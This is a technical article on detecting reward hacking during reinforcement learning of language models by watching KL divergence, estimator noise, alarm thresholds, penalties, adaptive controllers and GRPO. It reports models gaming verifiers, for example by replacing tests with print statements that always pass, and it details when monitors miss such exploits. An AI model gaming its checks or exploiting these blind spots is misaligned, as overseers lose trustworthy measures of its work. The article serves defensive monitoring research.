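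Real optimisers also don't usually apply natural policy gradient's correction. Rad and colleagues derive that, without it and with two outcomes, the update to the log-odds is proportional to h(1−h), so if the advantage of hacking is constant, the hack rate grows in proportion to [h(1−h)]². This makes the plateau much longer. If the log-odds again rise by 0.1 per step at half adoption, the hack rate needs 237 steps to go from 1% to 10%, compared with 24 on the logistic curve, and then only 33 steps to go from 10% to 50%. KL growth still peaks at about 0.17 nats per step, near a hack rate of 54%. This is a better case for the alarm because the surge follows a long quiet period. GRPO's reward rescaling changes the exponent again.

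Some exploits do not spread along a single S-curve. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding runs in which many rollouts tried to rewrite the test function from the first step. Most failed because the model wrote tests that its own solution couldn't pass. The policy then shifted to honest attempts, which also seldom succeeded, and later returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that always passed. In such a run, the final surge depends on the base rate of the version that works, which may be far lower than the rate of attempts.

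### When hacks and correct answers earn the same reward

In the one-exploit model, hacking earns more than the alternatives. But a verifier that accepts a hack usually gives it the same reward as a correct answer. The tilt then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the odds between equally rewarded responses stay the same as in the reference policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this known result as its baseline.

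Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time. However strong the tilt, the hack rate cannot exceed 1%, while KL rises by 2.3 nats as the policy learns the task. KL growth would therefore surge with almost no hacking. On a problem the reference policy can almost never solve, the same tilt would make hacks dominant.

Li and colleagues then tested whether training a real network preserves those odds. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted responses. That share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. When a single wrong answer worked on all 64, the final share averaged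 16.0% over ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times larger, the share rose in every run, by an average of 60 percentage points.

This happens because all the problems share one set of weights. Training raises a wrong answer's probability on every problem when the verifier accepts it on one, and lowers it when the verifier rejects it. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared. A home-made run_tests() function works on nearly every coding problem, so it resembles the wrong answer that the verifier accepted on all 64 problems. However, the experiment is very small, and Li and colleagues present the extension to large language models as a hypothesis.

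Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, find another reason for hacking to accelerate. In their equations, one of the forces that favour hacks over correct answers is proportional to the share of accepted responses that are already hacks, so it tends to strengthen as that share rises. Other forces can oppose it, so hacking won't necessarily grow.

These departures from the tilt may give KL growth an advantage over the reward curve. If hacks replace correct answers that earn the same reward, the proxy reward stays flat while the policy's probabilities change. In one experiment, Li and colleagues compared two fixes to a faulty verifier that removed equal numbers of errors. The policies ended up as much as 38 percentage points apart in true accuracy, although the verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 after both fixes. A reward chart would not have revealed the difference,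 but a KL chart might have, if the replacement was fast enough to stand out from ordinary learning.

### A correct skill can draw the same curve

Neither KL divergence nor the formula for g measures quality, so a correct but unfamiliar algorithm with the same base rate and adoption speed as the exploit would produce exactly the curve in the table.

A policy can learn a legitimate skill suddenly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a family of programming puzzles written in a language invented for the purpose. The starting model solved none of them in 128 attempts each. They first rewarded programs for the share of tests passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. The one-exploit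 formula gives a KL divergence of roughly 4.6 nats or more for a rise from a base rate below 1% to nearly every response, at least as much as when an exploit that began at 1% takes over completely.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this shape. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answers. The paper proves that when training mixes short and long tasks, the policy moves from one length to the next through a long plateau with almost no reward, followed by a rapid rise to mastery. During the plateau, updates from the shorter tasks keep improving the abilities that the longer ones need.

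The two cases might differ in how many prompts change at once. A trick that works everywhere can spread across all prompts together, while ordinary skills may arrive problem by problem. If a change worth 6.9 nats reached different prompts at different times, spread evenly over 300 steps, average KL growth would be 0.023 nats per step, far below the peak of 0.176. This difference would make the alarm more useful, but in Sun and colleagues' puzzles a correct method can also spread through a whole family of problems at once. More generally, Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor restricted to the training record cannot distinguish accepted errors from correct answers.

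## How is KL growth measured and turned into an alarm?

The one-exploit model assumes that engineers know the exact KL at every step. In practice they estimate it from a few hundred rollouts, and the noise in that estimate limits how early an alarm can fire.

### Estimating KL from rollouts

The program scores each token of the policy's latest rollouts under both models and computes r = π_ref/π, the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's. Two estimators turn these ratios into a KL reading:

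- k1 = −ln r
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r

k1 is the token log-ratio introduced earlier, and the program adds up and averages k3 in the same way. The names follow Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short note that many training libraries draw on.

Both estimators are unbiased, which means that their errors average out to zero. For k1 this follows directly from the definition of KL. k3 adds the term r − 1. When the tokens come from the current policy, the average of r is

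Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1,

so the extra term averages zero. This holds at every position in a response, whatever text came before it, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, prove that the sums over whole responses are therefore unbiased too.

The extra term in k3 reduces noise. k1 is negative whenever the policy writes a token that the reference policy rates as more likely than the policy does, while k3 is never negative, because ln r never exceeds r − 1. In the earlier coding prompt, training raised the share of responses with home-made tests from 1% to 50%. If we treat that choice as a single token, a response with home-made tests scores 3.91 on k1 and 2.93 on k3, and any other response scores −0.68 and 0.30. Both estimators average 1.61 nats, but the standard deviation is 2.30 for k1 and 1.32 for k3.

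k3's advantage over k1 is largest when the two distributions are close. Schulman compared two normal distributions 0.005 nats apart and found a standard deviation of 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. At 0.5 nats the figures were 2 and 1.7. Calculating the variances for such pairs shows that k3 becomes noisier than k1 above about 0.63 nats, because a few samples with a very large r dominate the average. k3 is therefore better suited to single tokens, where the KL is usually a few thousandths of a nat, than to one ratio for a whole response. Schulman's third estimator, k2 = ½(ln r)², overstated the KL by 25% at 0.5 nats, so it is a poor choice for cumulative KL.

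*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise further by averaging over all possible next tokens at each position, instead of using only the token the policy sampled. It also helps to check that the training software records KL. According to *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), Hugging Face's GRPO trainer reports the `kl` metric only when the KL coefficient is above zero.

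### When the rollouts are stale

The proof for k3 requires tokens sampled from the current policy. Trainers often break this condition by making several updates on one batch, or by generating rollouts in parallel with training so that some come from a policy several updates old. Call that older policy μ. If the program scores its rollouts with the current policy's probabilities, the average of k1 is

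D(μ‖π_ref) − D(μ‖π).

This estimate equals the old policy's KL from the reference policy minus the KL between the old policy and the new one. The second term is never negative, so the estimate can't exceed the old policy's KL, however far the new policy has moved.

Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit 1% of the time, and a large update raises the hack rate from 10% to 20%. The true KL rises from 0.14 to 0.43 nats. On rollouts from the old policy, k1 estimates it at 0.11, so the charted KL falls while the true KL triples. k3 estimates it at 0.23, about half the true value. According to PyTorch's documentation for *k3_kl_token_estimate*, k3 on tokens from another source is still a non-negative divergence but no longer estimates either KL.

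In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) name two remedies, fresh log-probabilities and importance correction. Importance correction multiplies each value by π/μ, which restores the right average (0.43 in the example). *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies an error in this weighting in GRPO's KL term. The weights also multiply together over a long response and become very noisy, as Shah and colleagues point out. A simpler option for an alarm is to score each rollout with the probabilities of the policy that wrote it. This gives an unbiased estimate of the older policy's KL, and its only drawback is that it arrives a few steps late.

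### How averaging changes the curve

A batch contains thousands of token values, and averages computed in different ways can move in opposite directions. In the invented example below, an honest response has 1,000 tokens and contributes 4 nats of KL, while a hacking response contributes 8 nats.

| Batch | Mean per response | Mean over all tokens | Mean of each response's per-token value |
|---|---|---|---|
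| All honest | 4.0 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| Half hacks of 200 tokens | 6.0 | 0.0100 | 0.0220 |
| Half hacks of 4,000 tokens | 6.0 | 0.0024 | 0.0030 |

If the hack shortens responses, both per-token averages exaggerate the change, and if it lengthens them, both averages fall even though the KL per response has risen by half. Engineers who monitor KL should therefore plot response length alongside it. Von Csefalvay calls length one of the earliest indicators of reward hacking and suggests recording its distribution before reinforcement learning begins.

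Sampling different prompts at each step also adds noise. Deng and colleagues used 16 prompts per step. If KL has a standard deviation of 2 nats across prompts, the average over 16 random prompts has a standard deviation of 2/√16 = 0.5 nats, and extra rollouts per prompt do not reduce this. A curriculum that moves from easy to hard prompts could also produce a trend in KL unrelated to hacking. Measuring KL on the same prompts at every step avoids both problems, provided the exploit works on those prompts.

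An average can also hide a change in a small part of the data. Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute KL's blindness to small exploits to the way it pools every token-level deviation into one number. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026), an engineering post from January, describes a related problem in agents that use tools. After a tool call, the agent often faces text that the reference policy finds improbable. In small experiments, the largest log-ratios in these contexts kept growing, while loss, reward, entropy and mean KL stayed stable. The post proposes three diagnostics:

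- The 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio per token, computed separately for text before and after tool calls.
- The full distribution of those log-ratios in early, middle and late training, to see whether its right tail is stretching.
- The effective sample size, which falls when a few samples carry most of the weight. The usual formula is (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w.

Microsoft's post is about unstable training and treats reward hacking as a separate kind of failure, but rare exploits raise the same difficulty. In the one-exploit model, mean KL barely rises when 1% of rollouts hack, although each hacking response is ten times as likely as under the reference policy. Separating the data matters more than the choice of percentile, because if hacking text makes up 1% of all tokens, the 95th percentile over the whole batch rises only to about the old 96th.

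### How noise delays the alarm

Suppose the noise in each step's KL reading is independent from step to step, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 nats. The difference between consecutive readings then estimates the growth rate with a standard deviation of σ√2, or 0.71 nats per step. The exploit that takes over at 0.1 log-odds per step never pushes KL growth above 0.176 nats per step, so a single difference is too noisy to reliably detect it.

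Fitting a least-squares line to the last W readings works much better. The slope's standard deviation is about σ√(12/W³), which is 0.019 nats per step for W = 20. An alarm set three standard deviations above a known, constant healthy growth rate would fire when the slope exceeds that rate by 0.058 nats per step.

The exploit's own growth rate passes the 0.058 threshold at step 51, when 14% of rollouts hack. The fitted line lags by about ten steps because it reflects growth over the whole window. When fitted to the model's exact KL values, it is expected to cross the threshold at about step 60, when 29% of rollouts already hack and nine steps before half of them do. Noise alone will exceed the threshold about once in 740 steps, and false readings will often come in clusters because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 readings.

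The alarm fires much earlier when there is less noise. If using a fixed set of prompts removes the variation between prompts, and responses vary by 2.3 nats as in the coding example, σ falls to 2.3/√256 = 0.14. The alarm then fires at around step 48, when about 10% of rollouts hack.

A longer window helps detect exploits that the policy adopts slowly. At an adoption speed of 0.02, KL growth peaks at 0.035 nats per step, which is below the threshold for a 20-step window even with σ = 0.5 and a flat baseline. With a 100-step window, the threshold drops to 0.005 and the alarm fires at a hack rate of about 15%, nearly 90 steps before the rate reaches 50%. But the engineer doesn't know the adoption speed in advance, and running several windows at once produces more false alarms.

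KL acceleration is much harder to measure. An estimate from fitting a parabola to W readings has a standard deviation of about σ√(720/W⁵). For W = 20 and σ = 0.5, this is 0.0075, slightly more than the exploit's peak acceleration of 0.0073.

### Rolling and frozen baselines

rlwatch is an open-source Python library that monitors reinforcement learning runs and sends alerts by Slack, email and other channels. Its KL detector, as *KL divergence explosion* describes it, computes a z-score:

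z = (current KL − mean of recent KL) / standard deviation of recent KL

By default, "recent" means the last 100 steps, after a warm-up of 20. The detector issues a warning when z exceeds 3 and a critical alert when it exceeds 4.5. It compares the level of KL with its recent values and does not use the growth rate.

The baseline follows slow drift without raising an alarm, as its documentation notes, but it also follows fast drift if the drift is smooth. If KL has grown from zero in proportion to the step number raised to the power p, and the window covers that whole period, then z = √(2p+1) when noise is negligible. The speed of growth cancels out because faster growth increases the latest value's distance from the mean and the spread of the recent values by the same factor. Steady linear growth therefore gives a z of 1.73, and the quadratic growth of ordinary training gives 2.24. For z to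 reach 3, KL would have to grow as the fourth power of the step number.

On a flat baseline with σ = 0.5, z reaches 3 at around step 67 of the one-exploit run, when 45% of rollouts hack. If the same exploit takes over at around step 100 of a run where ordinary learning follows D = 0.002·t², z peaks at about 2.5 and the detector doesn't fire.

rlwatch also offers a frozen baseline, which keeps the first full window's mean and standard deviation for the rest of the run. This catches drift, but healthy learning is also drift. On the same quadratic path with no exploit, a baseline taken from the first 100 steps has a mean of 6.7 nats and a standard deviation of 6.0. The warning then fires at step 111 and the critical alert at step 130. In effect, the frozen detector is a limit of about 25 nats on total KL.

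According to rlwatch's *Detectors*, a detector that has fired will not fire again at the same severity for 100 steps by default. The exploit in the one-exploit model goes from 1% to 99% of rollouts in 92 steps, so a false warning just before that rise could suppress the real one, leaving no alert unless KL rises far enough to trigger a critical one. The library's announcement demonstrates rlwatch on a synthetic trace and a small GPT-2 run, and the alert in both is for entropy collapse.

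### Testing the growth rate

Von Csefalvay's monitoring code comes closer to a growth alarm because it fits a least-squares line to up to 50 recent KL readings and logs the slope. It also logs `kl/acceleration`, the mean of the second half of the window minus the mean of the first half, but this difference measures growth. If KL rises by a steady 0.02 nats per step, the logged acceleration over a full window is 0.5, when the true acceleration is zero. The code also appends every KL metric it finds to a single list, so in a PPO log that contains both `objective/kl` and `policy/approxkl_avg`, it would fit the line to a mixture of cumulative KL and update KL.

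Even a correct slope can trigger a false alarm if the baseline is unsuitable. On the path D = 0.002·t², the growth rate rises by 0.08 nats per step from one 20-step window to the next, which exceeds the alarm's margin of 0.058 without any hacking. The slope of √D is a better quantity to test because it is constant on this path.

A cumulative-sum test, which statisticians developed for quality control, adds up small deviations that persist. None of rlwatch's detectors works this way. To look for a change in the slope of √D, an engineer could:

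1. Fit a straight line to √D over an early stretch of the run.
2. At each later step, subtract the line's prediction from the new reading and divide by the noise in one reading. Call the result e.
3. Update a running total, S = max(0, S + e − 0.5). The allowance of 0.5 keeps ordinary noise from building up.
4. Raise the alarm when S exceeds 5.

If √D starts to climb faster than the line, e grows at every step and S rises quickly. With normal noise and an exact baseline, these settings give a false alarm about once in 940 steps. In the quadratic run, where the exploit grows fastest at step 100, the test fires at around step 82. About 18% of rollouts hack at that point, and half of all rollouts do 15 steps later.

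The weakness is the baseline. If the engineer fits the line to steps 21 to 70 with σ = 0.5, its typical error by step 82 is 0.7 times the noise in one reading. That exceeds the allowance, so S would drift upward in about a quarter of healthy runs. Refitting the line reduces this error, but a line fitted to recent steps may include the exploit's early growth in the baseline. The square root also needs a positive number, and k1 readings can be negative, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes. k3 avoids this problem.

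### Reading the rollouts instead

The rollouts used to estimate KL can also be checked directly for hacks. In the one-exploit run, a batch of 256 rollouts initially contains 0.26 hacks on average. If a program can recognise the exploit, an alarm set to fire at four hacks in one batch would do so by about step 27, when 1.5% of rollouts hack. That is 33 steps before the 20-step KL slope alarm, and at the starting hack rate, chance alone would trigger it only about once in 7,000 steps. Deng and colleagues counted hacks this way at every step of 325 runs, covering more than 19.3 million rollouts.

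Someone who doesn't know the exploit in advance can still find it by reading rollouts. At step 47, when 10% of rollouts hack, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one hack, though the reader must also recognise it as a hack.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested how well language models can find when reward hacking begins. They gave an AI agent the logged prompts, responses, scores and grading rubrics from six hacked runs, but not the planted bias. In five runs, the best version of the agent placed the onset within 16 steps of the reference onset. In the sixth it was 82 steps late, although its answer fell within the range that their thresholds allowed. Two simpler monitors read three rollouts at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and both missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A live alarm would probably do worse than the agent, which had complete logs and could compare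 early responses with late ones.

The slope alarm would be late under another definition of onset. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as hacking once its responses that exploit the loophole outnumber its correct ones, or once its accuracy falls below half the starting model's. If 12% of responses are correct, about the starting model's rate in that work, hacking in the one-exploit run begins at step 50. The 20-step slope alarm then fires ten steps after onset instead of nine steps before it.

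rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* watches the rewards instead. It fires when their variance exceeds three times an early baseline, or when a statistical test finds that they form two clusters. In Deng and colleagues' coding environment, the variance triples when the pass rate goes from 1% to 3.1%. If 20% of programs already pass, the variance can rise by at most 56%, so that check never fires.

KL can still help people choose which rollouts to read. The program already has a log-ratio for every response, so it can sort the rollouts for each prompt and show those least likely under the reference policy first. An exploit that was rare before training should appear near the top, along with any new legitimate skill. rlwatch's *Playbook* lists inspection as the first step after a reward variance alarm, but as the last of four steps after a KL alarm. The first step after a KL alarm is to double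 or triple the KL coefficient, which also changes the curve that the alarm is based on.

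## What do KL penalties and adaptive controllers do to the signal?

The one-exploit run had no KL penalty. Many trainers subtract the KL times a coefficient β from the reward, and some also adjust β during training to hold KL near a target. Both practices change the KL curve that the alarm monitors.

### A fixed penalty

With a fixed penalty, training maximises the mean reward minus β·D. The best policy under this objective is the reference policy tilted with strength λ = 1/β, so KL stops growing when the tilt reaches that strength. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even when the reward is perfect.

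The approach to the optimum follows from the earlier model. Under the penalty, a response effectively earns r − β·ln(π/π_ref). For a tilted policy the log-ratio is λr − ψ, so the effective reward is (1 − βλ)·r plus a constant. Each step then adds η(1 − βλ) to the tilt instead of η, and the KL growth rate becomes

g = η·λ·(1 − βλ)·Var(r).

If the variance of the reward stays constant, KL growth rises until λ reaches half its final value and then falls. For example, an ordinary learning path might follow D = 0.002·t² without the penalty. With the penalty, at η = 0.1 and β = 0.1, KL growth peaks at 0.10 nats per step at step 69, when KL is 5 nats. KL eventually levels off at 20 nats. Without the penalty, growth at step 69 would be 0.28 nats per step and still rising. The penalty slows growth whether or not the policy has begun to hack.

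The penalty also makes √D rise steeply at first and then flatten, so it no longer follows the straight line that the previous section used as a baseline. A line fitted to early steps soon lies above the readings, so an exploit must raise √D back to that line before the cumulative-sum test can detect it. An engineer would need to fit a curve that levels off instead.

The next table shows the effect of the penalty on the exploit whose base rate is one in a thousand. The exploit earns one point more than other responses, so its log-odds again rise by 0.1 per step at first.

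| β | Step at which half of rollouts hack | Final hack rate | Peak KL growth (nats per step) | Final KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 100% | 0.176 | 6.9 |
| 0.05 | 85 | nearly 100% | 0.114 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 117 | 96% | 0.055 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | never | 13% | 0.004 | 0.5 |

A larger β delays the jump in KL and makes it less steep. At β = 0.1 the policy still ends up hacking 96% of the time, but KL growth never reaches 0.058 nats per step, the threshold for the 20-step slope alarm when measurement noise is σ = 0.5. Measuring on a fixed set of prompts cuts the noise to σ = 0.14 and the threshold to 0.017 nats per step. The alarm then fires at about step 67, when 12% of rollouts hack, and the share reaches half 50 steps later. The penalty gives an engineer more time, provided the KL readings are precise enough to show the smaller jump.

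A penalty also makes a late exploit easier to detect, because rising background growth would otherwise hide it. Once ordinary learning has levelled off, KL barely grows in a healthy run, so any sustained new growth stands out.

### Does a penalty prevent hacking or only postpone it?

Gao and colleagues trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL coefficients. The gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, with or without a penalty. A larger penalty made the gold score settle earlier, which they compare to early stopping. They caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

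At the same KL, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the early-stopped ones but similar gold scores, so the gap between proxy and gold was larger. The two procedures must therefore have produced different policies. One possible reason is that penalised runs take many more steps to reach a given KL, and the policy may use the extra steps to exploit the proxy. Another is that the penalty removes drift that doesn't raise the proxy score, since the tilted policy has the highest proxy score possible at its KL. If the proxy were nearly identical to the gold model, a higher proxy score would mean a higher gold score, and the penalty should no longer be equivalent to early stopping.

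A flat KL curve therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking. In the invented run whose gold score reaches its peak of 0.90 at 20 nats, a penalty that lets KL settle at 40 nats leaves the gold score at 0.83, even though KL has stopped growing. Reusing a KL threshold from an unpenalised run in a penalised one is also risky, because the gap between proxy and gold means the same KL may come with more exploitation.

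In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and measured its win rate, which is how often another language model preferred its responses to those of the starting model. Raising the KL penalty β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. Capping the reward had a similar effect. They plotted win rates against the number of training examples rather than KL, so the result fits Gao and colleagues' account, in which a stronger penalty keeps the policy at an earlier point on the same curve.

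The effect of a KL penalty depends on the size of β relative to the reward. At β = 0.1, a policy that switches entirely to an exploit the reference policy uses once in a thousand samples incurs a penalty of only 0.69 points. In Deng and colleagues' coding environment, hacking raises the reward of a wrong solution by 3 points. With those raw rewards, on problems the policy otherwise fails, β would have to exceed 0.43 to keep the final hack rate below half.

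### A controller that holds KL at a target

The plateau under a fixed β is hard to predict. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β after each update:

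1. Compute the relative error, e = (KL − target) / target.
2. Clip e to between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1·e.

β rises when KL is too high, pulling the policy back towards the reference, and falls when KL is too low. The clip and the gain of 0.1 limit the change to 2% per update, so β needs at least 35 updates to double and about 116 to grow tenfold.

Suppose the KL has settled at a target of 10 nats during ordinary learning, with β = 0.1. The policy then finds the exploit from the table, whose frequency starts at its base rate at step 0. The figures below come from solving the model numerically, with exact KL readings.

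| Step | Hack rate | KL (nats) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2% | 10.0 | 0.100 |
| 65 | 10% | 10.3 | 0.104 |
| 95 | 28% | 10.6 | 0.122 |
| 130 | 40% | 10.0 | 0.139 |
| 165 | 50% | 9.7 | 0.126 |
| After settling | 68% | 10.0 | 0.130 |

KL overshoots its target by 6%, returns to it near step 128 and dips slightly below it. β rises by 39%, then oscillates around 0.130 with shrinking amplitude for several hundred steps. KL never grows by more than 0.016 nats per step, which is less than the noise in a 20-step slope (0.019 when σ is 0.5). A growth alarm would not detect the change, even though the policy's hack rate rises from almost zero to 68%.

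The controller keeps total KL constant partly by undoing some of what the policy had legitimately learned. When the run settles, the exploit accounts for 4.1 of the 10 nats, and the KL from everything else has fallen from 10 nats to 5.9.

### Why β carries the information

Under the tilt, dD/dE[r] = λ, and at the optimum λ = 1/β, so β is the extra proxy reward the policy could gain per additional nat of divergence from the reference. If β rises while a controller holds KL constant, each additional nat now yields more proxy reward, as happens when the policy finds an exploit.

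ln β is convenient to plot because each update adds about 0.1·e to it, making it a running total of the overshoots in KL. It resembles the cumulative-sum test of the previous section but has no allowance for noise. KL returns to its target after the exploit spreads, but ln β still includes the overshoot.

With σ = 0.5, noise in the KL readings makes ln β fluctuate around its settled value with a standard deviation of about 0.036. An alarm set three standard deviations above that value, at a rise of 0.11, fires at about step 81 in this example. At that point 19% of rollouts hack, and the share reaches 50% about 85 steps later.

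Like KL growth, ln β can't be used to tell an exploit from a correct new skill. It is also of little use before KL first reaches its target, because β falls throughout that period regardless of what the policy is learning.

### When the controller cannot keep up

If the exploit spreads faster than β can rise, KL exceeds its target by more than 20% and the clip takes effect. β then grows by 2% per update however far KL is above the target, so ln β rises in a straight line. During that stretch, KL growth is the useful signal.

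This is more likely when KL takes a long time to reach the target. If KL stays more than 20% below the target for the first 100 updates, β falls from 0.1 to 0.013. The penalty then barely slows an exploit that appears, and β needs at least 115 updates to rise to 0.13. Without a penalty, the exploit goes from 1% to 99% of rollouts in 92 steps.

The controller's speed also depends on the software. OpenDILab's *kl controller* replaces the fixed gain with n_steps/horizon. With a horizon of 10,000, a program that passes 1,024 rollouts as n_steps can change β by up to 2.05% per update, almost the same as Ziegler and colleagues' limit. A program that passes a single training step per update would need about 35,000 updates to double β, so β would stay nearly constant. KL in the example would then rise to 16.4 nats, as it would with β fixed at 0.1.

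Some controllers are faster. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, multiplies β by exp(α·(KL − target)), so a larger overshoot brings a larger correction, and α sets the speed. *Pixelis* (2026), on models that reason over images, uses a controller that responds to the current error, its running total and its latest change. Because the response to the latest change counters KL growth, a well-tuned version removes more of the signal that a growth alarm needs. The *Pixelis* target of 0.15 nats per token is loose, amounting to 150 nats in a 1,000-token response.

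Both controllers keep β between a minimum and a maximum. When β reaches its maximum, it stops moving, and KL can grow as it would under a fixed penalty of that size. A flat ln β therefore indicates no change only when β is away from its limits.

### The controller in the PPO paper

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an adaptive penalty that is easy to confuse with Ziegler and colleagues' rule, but it applies to update KL, which does not involve the reference policy. The penalty coefficient doubles if update KL exceeds 1.5 times its target and halves if update KL falls below the target divided by 1.5.

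On seven simulated robotics tasks, the best version of this controller scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 was the best result on each task. The best fixed penalty scored 0.72, and the clipping method that became standard PPO scored 0.82. *Beyond Importance Sampling*, a newer paper, uses the doubling rule with upper and lower limits on the coefficient.

This controller limits how fast the policy moves but not how far, so cumulative KL can still follow the quadratic path. When D = 0.002·t², each update has a KL of 0.002. The exploit adds ½s²·h(1−h) per update, where h is the share of rollouts that hack and s is the increase in the log-odds of hacking per update. When s is 0.1, this is at most 0.00125. If the target is 0.002, the total passes 1.5 times the target when 28% of rollouts hack, and the coefficient doubles. An exploit that spreads at half the speed adds at most 0.0003, which is too little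 to change the coefficient.

Gao and colleagues note that PPO's clipping also makes KL from the reference policy grow much more slowly if the implementation is well tuned. They could not explain why clipping seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty on this KL.

### What to watch in each regime

| Regime | KL from the reference in healthy learning | Quantity to watch |
|---|---|---|
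| No penalty | Accelerates | Slope of √D |
| Fixed β | Accelerates, then levels off | Departures of √D from a fitted curve that levels off; after that, any sustained growth |
| Controller near its target | Flat | ln β |
| Controller too slow, or β at a limit | As with a fixed β | As with a fixed β |
| Controller on update KL | Accelerates | Slope of √D, with the update coefficient as a weaker second signal |

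Engineers can't tell from the KL chart how a run penalizes KL, if at all, so they need to check the configuration, and the defaults have changed. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that practice has moved from controllers back to a small fixed β, or to no penalty in many recipes with verifiable rewards. Hugging Face's training library, TRL, included Ziegler and colleagues' controller until its developers removed it in a rewrite. Lambert also reports that the recipes for two recent large models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty on KL from a reference. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and co-workers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. In training from human preferences, however, Lambert writes in his textbook that a penalty on KL from the reference is still the most popular way to restrain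 the policy.

Training libraries still offer adaptive controllers as options. The October 2026 *Config Explanation* for verl, a widely used library, lists one with a KL target of 0.1 and a horizon of 10,000. By default, verl's controller type is fixed and the KL penalty in the reward is off. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* still includes a KL target and horizon for PPO, and PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements the rule of Ziegler and colleagues. Swift, another training library, gives PPO a KL coefficient of 0.05 by default.

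Most new reasoning and agent runs therefore probably belong in the first row of the table, where KL growth is easiest to interpret. But the same defaults often leave KL unmeasured. verl enables the reference model only when a KL term is in use, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* doesn't load it when β is zero, the default, to save memory and time. An engineer who wants the alarm without the penalty could set β to a value too small to affect training, such as 10⁻⁸, but would then have to score every rollout with a second model.

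## What does GRPO do to the signal?

Many recent training runs for reasoning models and agents use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It standardises rewards within small groups of rollouts, which changes how fast an exploit spreads. Its KL penalty also lowers a different divergence from the one being monitored.

### How one GRPO step works

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it to train its DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models. PPO needs a second network to predict rewards, while GRPO compares rollouts with each other. One step works like this:

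1. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G rollouts. Hugging Face's trainer uses 8 by default.
2. A scorer gives each rollout a reward r.
3. The trainer computes the rollout's advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage.
4. For each token, the trainer multiplies A by π/π_old, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. It repeats the calculation with the ratio clipped to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, and keeps the smaller result. Clipping removes the benefit of moving a token's probability far in one step.
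5. The trainer subtracts β times a KL estimate for each token, usually k3, then averages over tokens and rollouts. The optimiser changes the weights to raise this average.

The penalties in the previous section reduced the reward. GRPO's KL penalty is a separate term that the optimiser differentiates directly. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* notes this difference between GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that puts the KL into the reward.

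### KL growth no longer reflects the size of the reward gain

Suppose k of the G rollouts earn a high reward and the rest earn a low one. The group's standard deviation is proportional to the gap between the two rewards, so the gap cancels in step 3. Each high-scoring rollout gets an advantage of

A = √((G − k)/k).

A single success in a group of G gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for G = 16. In Deng and colleagues' coding environment, a home-made test function raises the reward of a wrong solution from 0.5 to 3.5. If it raised the reward to only 0.51, the advantage would still be 3.87.

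In the one-exploit model, the adoption speed s was proportional to the extra reward, so an exploit worth twice as much made KL grow twice as fast. Under GRPO, exploits worth very different amounts can produce the same KL curve if the rollouts in each group otherwise score the same. An exploit of a small flaw in an automatic judge can then spread as quickly as an exploit of a large one. If the scores already differ for other reasons, that variation determines the standard deviation, and a small exploit gets a small advantage. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, warns about the same effect in a group where one rollout scores 0.001 and the others score 0. Some implementations add a small constant to the variance, which weakens the effect when the score gap is very small.

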